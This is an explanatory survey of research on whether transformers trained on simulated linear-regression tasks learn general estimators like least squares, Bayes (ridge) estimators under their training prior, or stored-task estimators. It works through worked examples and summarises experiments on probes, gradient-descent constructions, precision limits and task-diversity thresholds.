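# Does a transformer trained on sampled tasks learn a general estimation algorithm or overfit to its training tasks?

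## What is being trained, and what would count as learning an algorithm?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to improve its predictions by using examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. A language model does this when a user types "hot, cold; wet, dry; tall," and the model continues with "short". Nobody can list all the tasks in a corpus of web text, so it is hard to tell whether such an answer comes from a general rule or from a near-copy of the exercise in the training text. Researchers therefore study a small version of the problem in which they control the training data. They simulate many statistics exercises, train a network from scratch to solve them from examples, and test it on new ones.

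The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Once trained, it takes in a dataset and returns a prediction in one pass, as a statistical formula would. A short proof shows that least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, works as well for steep lines as for shallow ones. But a transformer learns its procedure from its training tasks, and that procedure may work for every task of the same type or only for tasks that resemble the ones it was trained on.

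### The training procedure

The usual test bed is linear regression, which *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced for this purpose. Each task is an estimation problem defined by a hidden parameter, which in linear regression is a vector w of D numbers. Each example pairs an input x, also a vector of D numbers, with a target y = w·x + noise. The network's own weights, written θ, are separate from w.

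In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used D = 8, sixteen examples per task and noise with variance 0.25. One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a vector w from the task distribution, the probability distribution that supplies the parameters of the training tasks.
2. Draw sixteen inputs from a standard normal distribution and compute a target for each, with fresh noise.
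3. Put the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, and so on into the transformer.
4. At each position k, read off a prediction of yₖ from the input xₖ and the pairs before it.
5. Square the errors and average them over the positions and over a batch of 256 such sequences.
6. Adjust θ slightly in the direction that lowers this average, then start again with new draws.

Their standard run repeats this 500,000 times, which comes to 128 million sequences. The name for the whole process is meta-training, since each sequence is already a small learning problem. In symbols, it lowers the quantity

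L(θ) = E[ (1/K) Σₖ (f_θ(Sₖ) − yₖ)² ],

where K is the number of examples, Sₖ is the context available at position k (the earlier pairs and the new input xₖ), and f_θ(Sₖ) is the network's prediction. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, state the same objective for a network that outputs an estimate of the parameter itself.

The transformer has no built-in regression formula. It converts each x and each y into a list of numbers of the same length (128 in the network just described) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, pad each y with zeros to the length of an x, so that one linear map can convert both. In every layer, an operation called attention gives each position a weighted average of the information at other positions, with weights that depend on the content of those positions. A mask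 blocks all later positions, so the prediction of yₖ can use only k − 1 complete examples. A single pass therefore yields a prediction at every sample size from zero to fifteen, and the training loss averages over all of them.

This set-up changes what "overfitting" can mean. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, point out that every training step in such experiments uses newly drawn sequences, so the network never sees the same dataset twice. It therefore cannot memorise datasets in the ordinary way, but the list of parameters used to generate them can still be finite. For example, an experimenter may draw 64 vectors w once, at the start, and generate all 128 million sequences from them.

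### What perfect training would produce

Suppose that training succeeded completely, and the network reached the lowest average squared error that any function of the context can reach. Probability theory then fixes its output. Let Y be a random number and c a guess at it. Then

E(Y − c)² = Var(Y) + (E(Y) − c)².

The guess affects only the last term, so the best guess is the mean of Y. (MIT's *Bayes Estimation* (2013), a lecture handout, reaches the same result by setting a derivative to zero.) Now take the training loss at one position. An average over all training sequences equals an average over contexts S of the average error within each context:

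E(f(S) − y)² = E_S[ E( (f(S) − y)² | S ) ].

A perfect network can return a different number for every context, so it minimises each inner average separately, and by the rule above it returns the mean of y given S. The noise in y averages to zero, and the new input x carries no information about w. The mean is therefore ŵ·x, with

ŵ = E(w | data) = ∫ w p(w) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) dw ÷ ∫ p(w) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) dw.

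Here p(w) is the task distribution, and the product is the likelihood, the probability of the observed targets if w were the true parameter. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior distribution of w. So ŵ is the posterior mean, which statisticians call the Bayes estimator under the prior p(w). This prior is the frequency with which the training program drew each parameter, not anyone's belief about w, which is why the task distribution is also called the training prior.

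The same algebra gives the error that imperfect training adds. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits a network's average error, measured against the noise-free target, into two parts. The first is the posterior variance, the uncertainty about the task that remains after seeing the examples, which no network can reduce. The second is the Bayes gap, the mean squared distance between the network's predictions and the Bayes estimator's.

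That distance is an average over the datasets that the training program generates. A dataset that the program almost never generates contributes almost nothing to the average, so a real network can depart from the Bayes estimator on that dataset without visibly raising its training loss. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, give a simple example. They trained 100 small networks (not transformers) on two inputs, 0 and 1, with the input itself as the correct label. All the networks did well on 0 and 1, but they disagreed on values in between, depending on the random numbers at the start of training. When the researchers added a little noise to the training inputs, so that values between 0 and 1 also occurred, the networks behaved far more predictably on those values.

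Strictly, the posterior is undefined only for data that the training process could never produce. In regression with Gaussian noise, every set of targets has some positive probability under every parameter, so the formula for ŵ always gives an answer. But a finite training set will in practice contain no data of probability 10⁻⁴⁰, just as it contains none of probability zero. Müller and colleagues also raise this problem. So we can derive what an ideal network would do on unfamiliar tasks, but we need experiments to find out what an actual network does.

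### The limit that the prior sets

Even an ideal network is limited to estimates within the convex hull of the parameter values that the prior permits, meaning the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes. This is because its estimate ŵ is a weighted average of those values, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. If every permitted w satisfies an inequality a·w ≤ b, then so does any such average, and the hull (with its boundary) is exactly the set of points that satisfy all such inequalities.

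If all training tasks have slopes between −1 and 1 and the true slope of a new task is 3, an ideal network will never estimate a slope above 1, even from a million examples. This restriction is harmless in some problems, such as the MIT handout's example of estimating an unknown probability with a prior on the interval from 0 to 1, because the true value must also lie in that interval.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, apply the argument to tasks whose vectors w all have length one and lie within an angle φ of a fixed direction, forming a cap on a sphere. The Bayes estimate can fall inside the sphere, because the average of several different unit vectors is shorter than one, so their statement that it must lie on the cap is slightly too strong. Their conclusion still holds. If φ = 60°, every point in the cap's convex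 hull has a component of at least 0.5 along the cap's axis, while the vector at the opposite pole has a component of −1. An ideal network's estimate must therefore miss that vector by at least 1.5, whatever the data.

More data can even make the estimate worse. In a second example from Müller and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the prior contains only two possibilities, a 30% and a 60% chance of heads. After a few tosses, the Bayes estimate is on average close to the correct 50%, because it mixes the two. With more tosses, the likelihood ratio in favour of 60% grows exponentially, and the estimate moves from near 50% to 60%.

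A Gaussian prior permits every vector, so its hull is the whole space and the hard limit disappears. A pull towards the centre of the prior remains, and for linear regression it has a simple formula.

### Least squares and ridge regression

Write the inputs of n examples as the rows of a matrix X and the targets as a vector y. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the w that makes the sum of squared errors ‖y − Xw‖² smallest:

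ŵ_OLS = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Ordinary least squares needs at least D examples. With fewer, many vectors fit the data perfectly, and the usual convention is to take the shortest. The formula contains no prior. When the inverse exists, the average of ŵ_OLS over repeated noise equals the true w, whatever w is. The expected squared error of ŵ_OLS then also depends only on the inputs and the noise variance, not on w.

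Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the sum of squares, which gives

ŵ_ridge = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. Raventós and colleagues use the fact that this is the Bayes estimator when each component of w comes from a standard normal distribution and λ equals the noise variance σ². The reason is short. Prior times likelihood is proportional to exp(−½[‖y − Xw‖²/σ² + ‖w‖²]), which is a Gaussian in w, and a Gaussian has its mean at its peak. The peak is where ‖y − Xw‖² + σ²‖w‖² is smallest, and that is the ridge solution.

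Ridge estimates are too small on average, by an amount proportional to w. For vectors of the size common in training, this shrinkage lowers the total error because it also damps the noise, but for a much larger w it raises the error. The matrix XᵀX grows with the number of examples while the penalty stays fixed, so ridge and OLS converge as n rises. They also converge as the noise variance goes to zero, provided there are at least D independent inputs, so an experiment with noiseless data and plenty of examples cannot distinguish them.

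### Three hypotheses about a trained network

*Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) divides the theory of in-context learning into two views of the network, as an approximation to a Bayes rule and as an algorithm running on the context. These views overlap, since ridge regression, for example, is both an algorithm and the Bayes rule for one particular prior. Whether a transformer has "learned an algorithm" is therefore too vague a question to test. A more precise question is how much its accuracy depends on which parameters were likely in training, and three answers are worth distinguishing.

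A network may have become a stored-task estimator. Suppose the training list holds M vectors w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ᴹ⁾, all equally frequent. The Bayes estimator for that list is

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

An estimator that stores the list of training tasks compares the data with every task vector on the list and averages the vectors, giving the most weight to those that fit best. With many examples, this amounts to picking the stored task that best fits the data. When the list is finite, perfect training would produce exactly this estimator.

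Another possibility is the Bayes estimator under the full training prior, the continuous distribution from which the experimenter drew the list of training tasks. For Gaussian tasks, this is ridge regression. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call the stored-task version the memorizing predictor and the continuous version the generalizing predictor, and they stress that both are Bayesian and differ only in the prior. By "out-of-distribution" they mean new tasks from the same continuous distribution, so a predictor that generalizes in this sense may still do badly on a parameter that the distribution makes improbable.

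The last candidate is a general estimator, a procedure whose accuracy does not depend on whether the parameter was likely, or even possible, in training. OLS is the standard example. A theorem in the MIT handout shows that, under squared error, an estimator that is correct on average for every parameter, as OLS is, can be a Bayes estimator only if it makes no error at all. So with noisy data, perfect training under a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to one) never yields exactly OLS. A network could come close to OLS if the prior were very wide, or it could reach OLS if it happened to miss the training optimum in the right way.

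"Overfitting to the training tasks" can therefore describe two different failures. A stored-task estimator results from training on too few tasks, and the remedy is to draw more from the same distribution. A Bayes estimator under the full prior fails because that prior matches the training distribution but not the test distribution. Training on more tasks from the same source only reinforces the prior.

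An experiment in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) isolates the latter failure. The networks received examples along with a description that gave the mean of the distribution from which w was drawn. In one training condition, the description was relevant only 90% of the time. When these networks were tested with no examples and descriptions that were always relevant, the best weight for the description was 1, but they gave it about 0.88, close to its reliability in training. A description alone doesn't show how reliable the test descriptions are, so the networks could use only the reliability they had learned in training. The opposite mismatch, with perfect descriptions in training and 90% reliable ones in the test, hurt performance only slightly.

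Comparing predictions on a few datasets will not always identify the prior. Aswadi and colleagues give an example of a regression with two weights and a single observation, x = (1, 1) and y = 1. A Gaussian prior and a "spike-and-slab" prior, which puts extra probability on weights at or near zero, both lead to the posterior mean (0.5, 0.5). The two estimators therefore make identical point predictions from that observation, although one posterior has a single peak and the other spreads its probability quite differently. A useful test must include tasks on which the candidate estimators make different predictions.

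### A worked example: estimating a mean

The smallest case that separates the three has one unknown number. Each observation is the true mean μ plus noise with variance 1, and the task is to estimate μ from n observations. This is regression with a constant input of 1, so XᵀX equals n and Xᵀy equals n times the sample mean. OLS gives the sample mean itself. If the training tasks have μ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the Bayes estimator is ridge with λ = 1, and the formula reduces to

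estimate = n/(n + 1) × sample mean.

In this example, the stored-task estimator's training list contains only the values −1, 0 and 1. The table shows what each procedure returns when the sample mean equals the true mean.

| True mean | n | Stored list (−1, 0, 1) | Bayes under N(0, 1) | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
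| 5 | 99 | 1.00 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

At a true mean of 1, the procedures are hard to tell apart. With four observations, the sample mean has a standard error of 0.5, which is large enough to hide the differences in the top row unless the experimenter averages over many datasets. With 99 observations, the differences almost disappear. At a true mean of 5, the stored-list procedure returns the largest value on its list, however much data it gets. The Bayes estimate starts one unit too low and gets closer to 5 as n grows, because the data outweigh the prior. The sample mean is about right at both sample sizes.

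Changing only the parameter would leave some doubt about which rule the network learned. An answer of 4.0 at n = 4 fits the Bayes estimator, but it also fits a network that multiplies every sample mean by 0.8, or one that cannot output anything above 4. At n = 99, both of these networks would still return 4.0, while the Bayes estimator returns 4.95. Changing only the sample size, at a true mean of 1, would reveal very little. If an experiment varies both, each candidate produces a different pattern of answers.

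The example also shows how weakly training separates the last two candidates. Averaged over the training prior, the expected squared error at n = 4 is 0.20 for the Bayes estimator and 0.25 for the sample mean. The Bayes estimator is more accurate when μ lies between −1.5 and 1.5, which covers about 87% of training tasks. At μ = 5 its error is 1.16, more than four times that of the sample mean, but only about one training task in 3.5 million has a mean above 5. At n = 99 the average errors are 0.0100 and 0.0101, so a network that switched from one procedure to the other at that sample size would show almost no change in training loss.

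A real transformer may also match none of the three columns. When Müller and colleagues gave a network datasets that were less and less probable under its training prior, its predictions first followed the exact posterior, and then it did something like copying the nearest example.

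## What first suggested that transformers learn textbook estimators?

In 2022, three research groups found that trained transformers closely matched standard regression methods. They proposed that the networks had learned these methods by training on many regression tasks. Their evidence came mostly from the networks' predictions, but also from their internal activations and, for the smallest networks, their weights.

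### Least squares in 20 dimensions

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on linear tasks with 20-dimensional inputs. They drew inputs and weight vectors from standard normal distributions, added no noise to the targets, and gave the network up to 40 examples per task. They divided the squared error by 20, so always outputting zero would score about 1. Ordinary least squares (OLS) reaches zero error at 20 examples, because 20 equations determine the 20 unknown weights. The transformer's error was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. With fewer than 20 examples, it also performed about as well as OLS. Simpler methods, such as averaging the targets of the three nearest inputs, did far worse.

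They also held the examples fixed and changed only the new input. If a network applies a linear rule, the slope of its prediction with respect to that input is its implied estimate of w. This slope pointed almost exactly along the true w once there were 20 examples. With fewer, it pointed along the part of w that the examples could determine.

The network could not have reached this accuracy by reusing stored training tasks. It was trained on about 32 million weight vectors, and the one closest to a new task would still give an error of about 0.2, more than 300 times the network's error at 40 examples. Another network, trained on only 10,000 vectors, reached a similar accuracy, although the closest of those vectors would give an error of about 0.5.

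That leaves the Bayes estimator under the full training prior and the general estimator. The two make the same predictions on noise-free data of this kind, even with fewer than 20 examples. In that case, the Bayes estimator sets the part of w that the examples don't determine to its prior mean, zero, which gives the shortest vector that fits the data. OLS gives the same vector. A perfectly trained network would therefore match OLS here whether or not it had learned anything that works more widely.

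Because performance on familiar data might mislead, Garg and colleagues tested the same network on several kinds of changed data. The table gives the network's error with 40 noise-free examples. OLS has zero error in every row.

| Change at test time | Transformer's error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0006 |
| New input with different signs from the examples | 0.004 |
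| Weights multiplied by 1/3 | 0.0012 |
| Weights multiplied by 2 | 0.0016 |
| Weights multiplied by 3 | 0.028 |
| Inputs multiplied by 1/3 | 0.30 |
| Inputs multiplied by 2 | 0.043 |
| Inputs multiplied by 3 | 0.58 |

In the third row, every example input had the same pattern of positive and negative coordinates, while the new input usually had a different one. The transformer did not fail badly, as a method that relies on similar examples would. When the researchers made the input variances very unequal across directions, the transformer matched OLS with up to 10 examples and then stopped improving.

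They concluded that the network had learned linear regression with some generality. That fits the upper rows, but the scaling results are harder to reconcile with OLS. Tripling w triples every target, so if the network had scaled its answers to match, its squared error would have risen at most ninefold, but it rose about 46-fold. Larger networks often did considerably better on changed data even when their error on ordinary data had hardly changed, so training loss is not enough to determine how a network behaves on other data.

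The test with noisy targets gives more support to the algorithm view. Garg and colleagues added noise of variance 1 to the example targets, although the network had been trained without noise. With this noise, the error of OLS peaks near 20 examples, where the fit must pass through every noisy target and small errors in the targets can cause large errors in w. With more examples, the noise averages out and the error falls again. The transformer's error had the same peak, and away from it the two curves nearly coincided.

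The fall after the peak is the more informative part. With more than 20 noisy examples, no single w fits all of them, so noise-free training could never have produced such a dataset and perfect training does not determine the answer. A network that solved for w from 20 examples and ignored the others would have done perfectly well in training, but it would not have improved here. This network combined the surplus examples much as OLS does. (Ridge would have been better still, but noise-free training gives a network no reason to learn it.)

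### The closest estimator depends on the noise and the depth

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, asked which of several textbook methods a trained network most resembles. They proposed that the network builds a small regression model in its activations and updates it as new examples arrive. To measure the resemblance, they gave the network and each method the same datasets and averaged the squared difference between their predictions. This is a better test than comparing accuracy, because two methods can be equally accurate and still make different predictions.

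For noise-free tasks with D = 8, a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with OLS at almost every sample size. The researchers then trained networks on noisy data, with different values of the noise variance σ² and the variance τ² of the weights w. For these tasks the Bayes estimator is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ². The conference version, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), reports the distances, averaged over sample sizes too small to determine w. The table below shows these distances divided by the number of dimensions, in units of 0.00001.

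| Comparison method | σ²/τ² = 0 | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.3 | 13 | 40 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/16 | 11 | 3.3 | 11 | 82 | 292 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/9 | 35 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 45 | 215 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/4 | 169 | 86 | 44 | 3.3 | 68 |
| Ridge, penalty 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75 | 6.1 |

In every column, the network is closest to the method with the Bayes penalty for that training distribution. At the highest noise level, it is almost 70 times closer to the ridge estimator with that penalty than to OLS. So the match with OLS in the noise-free experiments was a special case of a match with the Bayes estimator.

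Garg and colleagues found similar results for other kinds of task. When only 3 of the 20 weights were nonzero, a transformer trained on such tasks had errors of 0.58 with five examples and 0.09 with ten. Lasso, a variant of least squares that favours zero weights, had errors of 0.62 and 0.08, and OLS did clearly worse than either. On small random decision trees, the transformer's error with 100 examples was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when the researchers gave it only the signs of the inputs, which were all that mattered in these trees. The transformer had learned this kind of regularity from its training tasks, so its advantage is evidence that it had adapted to the task distribution, but little evidence of how it would do on other kinds of tree.

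The algorithm a network most resembled also depended on its depth. In noise-free experiments, Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Gradient descent starts from some w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched OLS. The researchers described these as distinct algorithmic phases.

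A less dramatic reading is that all the networks approximate OLS, and the shallow ones do it less accurately. Each eigenvector of XᵀX has an eigenvalue s, which is large when the inputs vary a lot in that direction. In that direction, ridge regression with penalty λ recovers a fraction s/(s + λ) of the OLS estimate of w, and k steps of gradient descent from zero with step size η recover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ. With a suitable step size, both fractions are close to one for large s and close to zero for small s. An unfinished calculation of OLS can therefore look like ridge regression, even if nothing in the network corresponds to a penalty.

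### What a probe can show

Similar predictions don't show how a network computes them. Akyürek and colleagues studied this with probes, small models trained to predict a chosen quantity from another network's activations. They froze a transformer trained on four-dimensional tasks and probed it for the vector Xᵀy and the OLS estimate of w. The probes could read Xᵀy from about layer 7 and w from about layer 12. This is the expected order, because the textbook formula uses Xᵀy to compute w.

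The probes did badly on the input layer, where all the data were available, and they recovered Xᵀy less well from a control network whose training tasks all had the same w. Both results count against the possibility that the probes were flexible enough to compute w themselves from a copy of the data. However, small neural networks worked better as probes than linear maps did, so the quantities were not stored in the simple form that the researchers' theoretical construction would use.

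A quantity that can be read from a network may also play no part in its prediction. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) illustrates this with a single weight w. After one example (x₁, y₁), a network could compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply it by the new input x₂. It could also compute x₂/x₁ and multiply that by y₁. Both methods give the same answer, but only the first computes w.

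To test whether networks use w, Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 small transformers on tasks of the form y = wx and edited their activations so that the encoded w became 0.5. In 4 of the networks, the predictions changed as if the slope were 0.5. In 5 the edit worked partially, and in 16 it failed. Some failures are unsurprising because many of the smaller networks had no readable w to edit. A failed edit also doesn't prove that a network ignores w, since the edit may have missed a second copy of w or damaged something else. The four successes are better evidence that networks use w than accurate probes are.

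However, even a successful edit would do little to distinguish the three hypotheses, because OLS, ridge regression and the stored-task estimator all compute an estimate of w and multiply it by the new input. Finding that estimate inside a network shows that the network solves the problem by estimating w, but not whether the estimate would still be accurate for a w far from the training tasks.

### One attention layer as a gradient step

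The most detailed evidence concerns a much simpler network. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023, first released in 2022) showed that one layer of linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input.

Start from w = 0 and take the loss (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² over N examples. One step of size η gives

w₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ,

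so the prediction for a new input x is

w₁·x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

The prediction w₁·x is a sum over the examples in which each target yᵢ is weighted in proportion to the dot product of its input xᵢ with the new input x. Attention also computes a weighted sum. It adds up vectors called values, one from each position, and the weight on each value depends on the dot product of that position's key with the receiving position's query. Standard attention applies the softmax function to these dot products, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. Linear attention uses the dot products themselves as the weights. If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the query is x and the values are (η/N) yᵢ, the output of a linear attention layer is exactly w₁·x.

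The same layer can subtract w₁·xᵢ from each example's target yᵢ, leaving the prediction error. A second layer can then take a gradient step with these errors as targets and add its result to the first prediction, which is equivalent to taking another step from w₁. K layers can therefore perform K steps of gradient descent.

This shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on noise-free tasks with ten inputs and ten examples, and compared it with a gradient step whose size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two gave almost identical predictions and implied estimates of w. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched the constructed ones, and a layer with weights halfway between the two had the same loss, so training did find the construction for this network.

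The layer also behaved like gradient descent on unfamiliar data. When the researchers changed the scale of the inputs or of w, its loss changed just as the gradient step's did. On inputs with a larger range than in training, both quickly became inaccurate. A small example shows why. Take the two examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line with slope 2. A step of size 0.4 gives

w₁ = (0.4/2)(2·1 + 4·2) = 2,

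which is correct. Now double the inputs and keep the slope, so that the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8). The same step gives w₁ = 0.2 × (8 + 32) = 8, four times too large. The right step size depends on the size of the inputs, and training had fixed it for one range.

This network learned an algorithm in the strong sense that it exactly matches a named procedure, but that algorithm is not a general estimator. Because the match is exact, we can predict how the network will behave on new data, including where it will fail.

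The match became less exact as the networks grew. Linear attention networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues introduced a variant of gradient descent, GD++, to describe them. It also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for directions with unequal variance. GD++ fitted a five-layer network almost perfectly, but only after they tuned a step size and a correction strength for each layer, ten numbers in all. Averaging the trained and constructed weights, which had worked for one layer, now increased the loss. Networks with softmax and the other standard components matched the construction even less closely.

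*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that successive layers of a trained transformer behave more like iterations of Newton's method than steps of gradient descent. Newton's method here repeatedly improves an estimate of the inverse of the data matrix. Near the solution, it roughly doubles the number of correct digits per step, whereas gradient descent reduces the error by a roughly constant factor. Both methods end at the minimum-norm OLS solution, so researchers can distinguish them only by examining the intermediate layers.

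### Representing an algorithm and learning it

A proof that a transformer's weights can be set to carry out an algorithm does not show that training will find those weights. Akyürek and colleagues made this point about their own constructions, which give enough layers and hidden units to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. One construction adds examples to a ridge solution one at a time, and the number of hidden units it needs grows with D². Their trained networks came close to ridge predictions with only 16 hidden units for D = 8 and 32 for D = 16, so they were evidently using a method that needs fewer hidden units.

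Training can also fail to find a good solution that the architecture can represent. On 50-dimensional tasks, Garg and colleagues found that the loss barely fell in 500,000 training steps if they used the full problem from the start. The same kind of network came close to the best possible loss when they began with five-dimensional inputs and gradually added dimensions.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) reports a 2023 proof by Ahn and colleagues that the training optimum of a single linear attention layer is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which the layer multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix. Since that matrix minimises the average training loss, it depends on the training distribution. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) extends this kind of result to a one-layer linear attention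 model that writes out successive estimates of w before giving a final answer. Training leads this model to the heavy-ball method, a form of gradient descent that keeps some momentum from earlier steps.

Hagiwara's own work concerns an exact formula instead of repeated steps. To fit a line with an intercept and a slope, OLS has to divide by the variance of the inputs. Attention can multiply and add but cannot directly divide. Layer normalisation, a standard transformer component, divides each vector by its standard deviation. Hagiwara uses it to build a two-layer network that computes the OLS formula, approximately in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) and with fewer assumptions in the later paper.

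It is less clear whether training finds this solution. In each paper, Hagiwara trained ten networks and measured how closely the rescaling in the second layer followed the division in the formula. The correlation was above 0.9 in two of the ten runs in both papers. In the earlier paper, the most accurate network had a correlation of only 0.51, so it must have used some other method. In the later one, the best network's error was 0.000058, and four well-tuned steps of gradient descent had an error of 0.000061, so accuracy alone would not be enough to tell which procedure the network used. The networks were also trained with the OLS predictions themselves as targets, so the experiments cannot show that ordinary training on observed values of y would lead to OLS.

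### How exact is the match?

On noise-free data, transformers are far less precise than the textbook least-squares algorithm they were supposed to have learned, which is accurate almost to the limits of computer arithmetic. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the transformers' mean squared error stopped falling at about 10⁻⁵, while gradient descent reached about 10⁻¹⁴. In a fuller version, *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), the deepest transformers reached about 10⁻⁸, still roughly a million times the error of gradient descent.

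Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to multiplication. Gradient descent consists largely of products, and transformers had trouble learning even to multiply two lists of numbers element by element. Softmax attention cannot do this exactly, whereas gated convolutional layers can because they multiply their inputs directly. The group also trained a model to perform a single gradient update and then applied it repeatedly, which reduced the error by two orders of magnitude compared with transformers of the same size trained in the usual way.

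An error floor is only weak evidence that a transformer hasn't learned a general estimator in the statistical sense. An error of 10⁻⁵ hardly matters compared with the noise in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. A network with a fixed number of layers can also perform only a fixed number of steps, so we should expect some error to remain even if every step is correct. But the floor does rule out the literal claim that these transformers run least squares, or gradient descent to convergence.

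Scaling the targets is a more serious test because it concerns which problems the network can solve at all. Multiplying every target by 10 multiplies the OLS estimate by 10 and its squared error by 100. In the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, the same change multiplied the transformer's error by about 100 million. Garg and colleagues saw a far milder version of this effect when they tripled w. The transformer therefore can't be using a rule that works equally well for every w.

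Adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to cause a wrong prediction, give further reason for doubt. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which attacks designed for one transformer worked poorly on classical regression methods, and even on transformers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. If all of them computed the same function, an attack on one would work on the rest. Hill and colleagues (2025) also dispute the match with OLS, based on tests with changed inputs.

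None of this contradicts the close agreement that the first studies measured, because the candidate estimators nearly agree on ordinary data, as they did in the example of estimating a mean. Take the setting of Raventós and colleagues, with D = 8, standard normal inputs and weights, and noise variance 0.25, but give the estimators 40 examples. The estimation error of OLS adds about Dσ²/(n − D − 1) = 0.065 to its squared prediction error on a new input. The Bayes estimator, ridge with λ = 0.25, differs from OLS by

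ŵ_OLS − ŵ_ridge = λ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ ŵ_OLS.

Averaged over datasets, this changes predictions by a squared difference of only about 0.0007, roughly one hundredth of the error of OLS. A network could therefore closely match one of the two estimators and still appear to match the other. But if w is ten times as long as in training, the squared gap grows a hundredfold, to about 0.07, and ridge has about twice the error of OLS on the same 40 examples.

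## How many training tasks does it take to stop relying on stored ones?

A network trained on only ten regression tasks can lower its loss by storing all ten and identifying which one produced the examples. With a million tasks this is much harder, and a formula such as ridge regression may be easier to learn. Raventós and colleagues looked for the number of training tasks at which a transformer switches from using stored tasks to using a general formula.

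They fixed the task distribution, a standard normal in eight dimensions, and varied only M, the number of weight vectors drawn from it before training, up to 2²⁰ (about a million). They compared each trained network with the stored-task estimator for its own training tasks and with ridge regression, the Bayes estimator for the full Gaussian. They did this on the training tasks and on new tasks from the same Gaussian, always with fresh inputs and noise. Goddard and colleagues later varied how widely the tasks are spread, which is a separate kind of diversity.

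With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely followed that of the stored-task estimator, low on training tasks and high on new ones. With more training tasks, the network became more like ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge on new tasks. The stored-task estimator was still much worse than ridge on new tasks, so the training tasks were not dense enough to make the two estimators equivalent.

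Tests on weight vectors halfway between those of two training tasks showed the same pattern. A network trained on 32 tasks did as badly as the stored-task estimator, one trained on 1,024 did better but still worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

The change looks gradual in these results, but longer training makes it sharper. When the researchers doubled and quadrupled the batch size, networks trained on up to 16,384 (2¹⁴) tasks moved closer to the stored-task estimator, while those trained on 32,768 (2¹⁵) or more moved closer to ridge. The move toward ridge suggests that training doesn't just bring a network closer to the lowest possible loss, because then more sequences from the same list should always make it more like the stored-task estimator. Doubling the number of training steps had the same effect as doubling the batch size, so the researchers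 placed the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks.

### Why this is a departure from Bayes

Perfect training on any finite number of training tasks would produce the stored-task estimator. A network that behaves like ridge regression therefore has a higher training loss than the lowest possible, which is why Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian.

The transformer gives up a sizable reduction in loss by not relying on stored tasks. Under the Gaussian prior, n examples provide ½ log₂ det(I + XᵀX/σ²) bits of information about w, which averages about 22 bits for 15 examples in this setting. Picking out one of 32,768 vectors takes only 15 bits. By the end of a sequence, the stored-task estimator can therefore usually identify the exact vector, and then it makes almost no error beyond the noise. Ridge still has a squared error of about 0.3 on the noise-free target, more than the noise variance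 of 0.25.

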